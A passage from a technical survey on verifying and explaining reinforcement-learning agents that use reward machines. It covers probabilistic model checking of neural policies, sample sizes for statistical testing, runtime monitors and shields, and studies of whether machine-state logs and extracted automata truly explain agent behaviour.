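3. It uses the environment model to list every possible next state and its probability, and uses the labels to find the next machine state.
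4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each new pair until no new pairs appear.

The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities and has no choices left to make. The probability x of an eventual violation from each pair satisfies

x(s, u) = the sum over all s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × x(s′, u′),

where a is the policy's action and u′ is the next machine state. The value of x is 1 where a violation has occurred and 0 where one can no longer occur. For example, suppose an agent beside a decoration gets safely past it with probability 0.90, stays where it is with probability 0.08, and breaks it with probability 0.02. Then x = 0.02 + 0.08x, so x is about 2.2%. A probabilistic model checker solves thousands of such equations together.

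The tool COOL-MC builds these chains from neural network policies and passes them to the model checker Storm. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied it to an agent that maintains three bridges for 20 years. Each year, the agent chooses for each bridge whether to do nothing, carry out minor or major maintenance, or replace it, within a budget renewed every four years. The policy was a neural network with four hidden layers of 512 units each.

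The full environment model had 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain used to calculate the trained policy's failure risk had only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, because the policy never reaches many of the states that other policies could. Building and checking this chain took 51 seconds.

| Event within 20 years | Probability under the trained policy | Lowest probability any policy could achieve |
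|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 0% |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 11.9% | 0% |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 36.2% | 0% |
| The budget runs out | 0.0001% | 0% |

Gross takes the 3.55% failure rate as a sign that the learned policy is suboptimal, but the reward may also be part of the explanation. The agent's yearly reward is 1 minus a share of the maintenance costs, so even the best policy for this reward might allow a small risk of collapse to save money. Computing that policy's failure probability would show how much of the failure rate comes from the reward and how much from imperfect training.

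In another check, Gross altered the policy's input so that it always acted as if the last four years had begun, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the policy neglects maintenance near the end, since a collapse after year 20 doesn't reduce its reward. All these figures come from a model, and Gross made up most of its deterioration rates, so they are weak evidence about real bridges.

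A trained policy can also match the best possible result. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a policy for a 717-state model built from about 17,000 patient records. The survival probability under this policy was 87.51%, the highest any policy could achieve in that model. But the policy began as a copy of an optimal one computed by Storm, and during further training, software replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how close ordinary training comes to the optimum.

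Counting correct actions is a poor substitute for this kind of check. In Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly. In one run, a round of corrections raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4%, but the corrected policy violated a safety requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, it met the requirement again. A few errors can matter more than many correct actions if the agent often passes through the states where it makes them.

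These three studies don't use reward machines, but a reward machine would give the auditor a precise property to check, such as the probability that the coffee machine ends with a reward of 1. It would also help with a limitation of COOL-MC, which accepts only policies that depend only on the current state. An agent trained with a reward machine uses its history only through u, so adding u to the state meets this requirement. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the network represents u internally, because the chain depends only on the network's actions.

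The chain also contains the full environment state, so if the model includes whether a carpet is wet, the auditor can calculate how often the agent wets one, even though the reward machine has no event for it.

### Testing without a model

Many environments have no reliable model, so the auditor has to run the agent and count violations. If the true probability of a violation is ε per episode, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of ε or more with an error probability of at most δ, the auditor needs

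n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

episodes without a single violation.

| Violation rate to rule out | Episodes for 95% confidence | Episodes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their policies on 100 runs at a time, a common number in research. If a policy succeeds on all 100 runs, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3%. The bridge policy succeeds 96.45% of the time, so 20 simulated runs would include no failures almost half the time (0.9645²⁰ ≈ 0.49).

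These figures assume that the test episodes resemble real use and that the policy stays fixed, so the count has to start again after retraining. The auditor also has to choose the number of episodes in advance, because someone who tests twenty policies and reports the one with no violations may have picked the luckiest. Even a low rate can be too high for a busy robot. At one violation per 1,000 deliveries, a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day would break something about once every five days.

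The reward machine can do the counting. It updates its state from the labels at each step, which takes almost no computation, and it applies the same definition of success in every episode. The machine for the coffee task needs a small change first, because deliveries and broken decorations lead to the same end state. It must either record the final reward or have a separate state for failure. It also needs a deadline, because an agent that wanders the corridors may never reach an end state.

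The same monitor can keep running after deployment, stop the robot when a violation occurs and add each new episode to the evidence. But the monitor detects violations, such as a broken vase, only after they happen. Preventing them requires a shield, which is software that checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces unsafe ones. A shield needs at least a partial model of the environment to predict where each action may lead.

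A monitor that uses the same decoration detector as the training reward will miss the same broken vases, so at least some test episodes need an independent check.

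## Explaining an agent's behaviour by its machine state

Testing can show how often a robot breaks a vase, but people also want to know why it went where it did. A reward machine makes one kind of explanation easy to produce. Software records the machine state, the events and the reward at every step, so it can explain a move with an answer such as "it was in the state in which coffee is still needed". Whether this correctly explains the move depends on how the agent uses the machine state, and some agents never receive it.

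### A log of one delivery

Suppose the agent starts at a junction with the coffee one square to the right. The office is to the left, behind a wall, and two corridors of equal length lead round the wall, one to the north and one to the south.

| Step | Square | Machine state | Move | Events | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | junction | u₀ | right | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
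| 2 | coffee square | u₁ | left | none | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | junction | u₁ | up | none | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | north corridor | u₁ | left | none | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | north corridor | u₁ | left | none | u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | north corridor | u₁ | down | office | end | 1 |

A good explanation for why the agent went right at step 1 is that it was in u₀, where coffee is still needed, and the coffee was on the right. The log supports this explanation, because at step 3 the agent stood on the same square in u₁ and went up instead.

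Nobody can tell from the log why the agent took the north corridor instead of the south one. It was in u₁ the whole way, but it would also have been in u₁ in the south corridor, with the same events and the same reward. The explanation "It was taking the coffee to the office" is true of both routes.

*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) tested explanations that named the key points in an agent's plan. Participants gave them average ratings above 4 as reasons for the agent's next action, but only 3.38 as explanations of which route it would take. Many seemed to want more detail about the route.

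### Why a step earned a reward and why the agent took it

The log fully explains the reward at step 6. The machine was in u₁, the label was {office}, and the arrow for that label gives 1. This explanation doesn't mention the policy, so it holds for any agent that took the same steps. An agent that chose at random among its four moves at each step would produce this exact log about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 episodes. Its reward would have the same explanation, but it would have gone right at step 1 by chance.

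An explanation of the choice must link the machine state to the action. If the agent is optimal, the rewards can provide that link. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best return after each move from the junction is as follows.

| Move from the junction | In u₀ (no coffee yet) | In u₁ (has coffee) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |
| Up or down | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 |

The best move is right in u₀ and either up or down in u₁. An optimal policy that chooses its action based on the square and the machine state must therefore act differently in the two states. At this junction, the explanation of the choice does follow from the rewards.

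The explanation "because it still needs coffee" would be misleading if the coffee and the office lay in the same direction, since even a perfect agent would then make the same move whether or not it had coffee. Inferring the reason for a move from the machine state also fails for an agent that may not be optimal, which includes almost any agent that uses a neural network.

### How the machine state reaches the agent

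In some designs, each machine state has its own policy. Nodari and Cerutti describe QRM, an algorithm that learns a separate function for estimating future reward in each machine state. The machine state determines which function the agent uses to choose its action, so it is part of the cause of that action. The functions for u₀ and u₁ may still give the highest estimate to the same move on a particular square.

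The hierarchical method in *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) gives a more informative log. One policy chooses which machine state to reach next, and another chooses the moves that lead there. In the coffee-and-mail task, an agent that has fetched nothing is in the same machine state whether it is heading for the coffee or the mail. A log of the chosen target would show which item it was heading for. This is useful because Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, know of no objective method for finding an agent's "true" sub-goal in general.

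More commonly, a single policy receives the machine state as an input alongside the environment state. In ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues attach a plain English instruction to each machine state, together with a vector computed from that instruction, so a log could print the instruction as an explanation. But a neural network can learn to ignore any of its inputs. If the camera image already shows whether the robot is holding a cup, the network may rely on the image and ignore the machine state.

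An agent can also have its own memory and never receive the machine state. The reward machine then only calculates rewards during training, and software running beside the agent produces the log. Suppose such an agent has memorised the sequence right, left, up, left, left, down. It would produce the log above in every episode without keeping any record of coffee. The explanation would fit each step, but it would fail if somebody moved the coffee.

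### Changing the machine state and nothing else

If an explanation cites the machine state, an auditor can test it by changing that state while holding the environment fixed.

1. Take a step from the log, such as the agent at the junction in u₀, going right.
2. Write down what the explanation implies for another machine state. If the agent goes right because it needs coffee, then in u₁ it should go up or down.
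3. Give the policy the same environment state with u₁ in place of u₀.
4. Record whether the action changes as predicted, and repeat for many steps.

If the policy chooses its moves at random, the auditor can compare their probabilities in each machine state. If the agent goes right from the junction with probability 0.95 in u₀ and 0.05 in u₁, changing the machine state changes the probability by 0.90. If both probabilities are 0.95, an explanation that attributes the move to the machine state is false. The test should also include squares where the best move is the same in both states, because otherwise an agent that reacts to every change of input would pass.

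Some combinations of position and machine state make no sense. For example, the agent can't normally be on the coffee square in u₀, because stepping onto it moves the machine to u₁. A network's response to such a combination may be arbitrary if the input is unlike anything in its training. Agents that reuse each step's experience for other machine states have less of this problem, because they also learn from combinations they never reached.

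If a cup is visible in the camera image, an auditor who changes only the machine state gives the network contradictory inputs, and an agent that relies on the image will behave as before. The agent may then have acted as it did because it had no coffee, but not because it was in u₀. The auditor can test this by removing the cup in a simulator without changing the machine state.

Even if an agent passes the test at the junction, its choice of corridor may remain unexplained. For example, if it estimated the value of going north at 0.7301 and of going south at 0.7298, it went north because of a tiny error in its estimates. An auditor could find this explanation in the policy, but not in the log.

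### Agents that never see the machine state

When the agent doesn't receive the machine state, the auditor has no state input to change and must first find out whether the agent tracks the state at all. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studied this with hidden automata, whose states the agents never saw. The results are therefore relevant to agents that have only their own memory, not to agents that receive the machine state as an input or have a policy for each state.

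In each task, an automaton reads a sequence of symbols and updates its state after each one. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it gets to choose the current one, and how much time is left. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 if not. In the parity task, for example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the sequence must end with an even number of 1s.

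Even a perfect agent sometimes fails because of the random symbols. Allchin therefore divided each agent's success rate by the best possible one. If V(q, r) is the best chance of success from state q with r steps left, then

V(q, r) = 0.5 × (the highest V(q′, r − 1) over all symbols) + 0.5 × (the average V(q′, r − 1) over all symbols),

where q′ is the state that the symbol leads to. V(q, 0) is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. In the parity task, the agent chooses the last symbol half the time and can then always succeed. The other half of the time, success is a coin flip, so the best possible rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, or 67% of the best possible.

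The other measurement was a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the automaton's true state from the activity inside the agent's network. Its score is

(accuracy − m) / (1 − m),

where m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. An automaton failed the probe if the average score over five trained agents was below 0.5. Allchin confirmed that the same type of network could track the states almost perfectly when he trained it directly to do so, so a failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

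The main test used 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states. Of these, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The parity automaton is an example, because a 1 swaps "even" and "odd" and a 0 leaves both unchanged. Since different states never merge, an agent that loses track of the state can't recover it from the latest symbols.

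| Result | Permutation automata | Other automata |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the probe | 86 | 20 |
| Passed, with reward below 85% of the best possible | 8 | 13 |
| Passed, with reward of at least 85% | 9 | 17 |
| Total | 103 | 50 |

Agents mostly earned weak reward on the 106 automata where the probe failed to read the state. The median was 48% of the best possible reward, and agents reached 85% on only two. They reached 85% on 28 automata in all, and the probe could read the state in 26 of those, so an agent that did well in this sample had nearly always learned the state. Allchin chose the mix of automata deliberately, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. A more flexible classifier still failed on 103 of the 106.

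The coffee machine is not a permutation automaton, because the label {coffee} leads to u₁ from both u₀ and u₁. After that label, the current state no longer shows which of the two the machine was in. A patrol task also merges states in this way, but a task such as "press the switch an even number of times" would not. Allchin also derived seven automata from records of real processes, such as hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven. Typical reward machines are therefore probably among the easier cases, but agents also failed to learn 20 of the 50 other automata in the main test.

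In these results, agents rarely earn high reward without tracking the machine state, but it is possible. For one counting task with seven states and eight symbols per episode, Allchin calculated that a policy remembering only the last four symbols could earn 96% of the best possible reward. Explaining such an agent's behaviour by the full state would be wrong, and the error would be hard to detect from the agent's reward.

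An agent's network can also encode the machine state without the agent acting on it. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe read the state well, but the agents earned only 41% of the best possible reward. Allchin also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the seven-state counting task. In five of six runs, the reward came close to the best possible and then fell. In two runs whose reward had collapsed, the probe could still read much of the state.

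To test whether an agent uses the state, Allchin edited the network's activity to make it look like another state and checked whether the preferred action changed as the automaton predicts. For comparison, he made edits of the same size in random directions. In the seven agents given extra training to predict the true state, the edit produced the predicted action 32% to 68% of the time, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. Five agents were trained only on reward, in a task where the sequence had to end in 101. The edit worked no better than a random one in two of them and up to 47% of the time in the other three. So when an agent has its own memory, being able to read the state from its network is only weak evidence that it acted because it was in u₀, until the auditor has tried such an edit.

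### Automata extracted from the agent

Another approach is to extract an automaton from the policy itself. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) did this in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* for agents that played Atari games using a neural network with memory. Such an automaton describes the agent, whereas a reward machine describes what earns a reward.

They recorded the network's memory and its processed view of the screen during play, and trained two small networks to compress these into codes of −1, 0 and 1. They then inserted the small networks into the agent, so that everything it remembered or saw passed through the codes. Where this lowered the agent's score, they retrained it to imitate the original. Each distinct memory code became a state of an automaton, and a standard algorithm merged equivalent states.

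For the game Pong, this reduced more than 370 states to three, with a perfect score. Each screen code led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the agent did not use its memory. The automata for Bowling and Freeway each had only one screen code, so those agents ignored the screen. The Freeway agent moved up at every step. A reward machine would not contain these facts about the agents.

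An extracted automaton can also misrepresent the agent. In Breakout, the original agent scored 773 and the best extracted version scored 423, partly because the extracted version never learned to press the fire button after clearing the first board. Koul and colleagues did not work out what the states meant in any of the games.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states could hide what the agent was doing, because very different game situations ended up in one state. They kept the full automaton, hid the stretches with no branches, and examined the points where the agent's next state depended on the screen. They then removed the branches one at a time and checked whether the score fell.

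One Pong agent had a single decision point, reached once per round, where it chose between loops of moves according to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Removing every branch but one left the score unchanged. The same was true of every branch in all seven Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied. They compare this to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

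The north corridor could have an explanation of this kind. The ball's position did not matter strategically, though a person looking at the screen would expect it to, because these games always played out in the same way and a fixed sequence of moves could win. In two tasks with random starts, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, two meaningful decision points remained after pruning. In a lunar lander task, 184 or more remained, too many to summarise briefly.

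An auditor could run an extracted automaton and the reward machine side by side on the same episodes. If the same extracted state sometimes occurs when the machine is in u₀ and sometimes when it is in u₁, the agent's memory at those moments holds no record of the coffee, and any explanation that depends on such a record is false.

### Whether explanations of behaviour help people

A search found no study that tested explanations based on reward machine states with human users. The closest work explains the behaviour of agents that reason with explicit rules or goals. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) used an agent that satisfies a set of temporal logic rules as far as it can. The agent answers "why" questions by comparing what it did with what would have happened otherwise. People judged how intelligible its answers were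 and how much they trusted it.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers agents that choose actions from a tree of goals, and also uses coffee as its example. An explanation lists the goals, beliefs and preferences that led to an action. A recorded preference for one way of getting coffee over another can answer the kind of question that the log doesn't answer. These explanations come from the structure the agent uses to decide, whereas a log of machine states may come from software the agent never consults.

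Studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that people's opinions are a poor measure of whether an explanation works. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) showed 231 people the policy of a simulated self-driving car as a decision tree, a program, a paragraph of text or a simplified text. All four described the same policy exactly. Participants predicted the car's next moves in four videos, before and after seeing the explanation. Their predictions were significantly better with the tree than with either text, but they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. People could easily rate a log that prints a friendly English sentence for each machine state as useful, even if it didn't help them predict the agent.

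Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out what an agent was trying to do. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation of a decision and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

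| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% |

The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent had negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. Participants were often overconfident. When they felt very confident about a goal they had inferred from the next action, they were right only 21% of the time. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correspond to their accuracy either.

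Explanations can also fail to help people correct an agent's mistakes. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes in a driving simulation, along with changes to earlier actions that would have prevented the crashes. These explanations did not help non-experts diagnose or correct failures. The study required people to follow longer chains of events than earlier studies had, and an explanation from a long log of machine states might also require people to follow long chains.

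Machine states might do very well in a goal-identification study because a label such as "coffee is still needed" practically names the designer's goal, which may not be the agent's. If training had produced an agent that always walks to the brightest room, and the coffee happened to be there, participants would confidently give the wrong answer. A fair study would therefore include agents that fail the test of changing the machine state, and ask participants to predict what each agent does after somebody moves the coffee.
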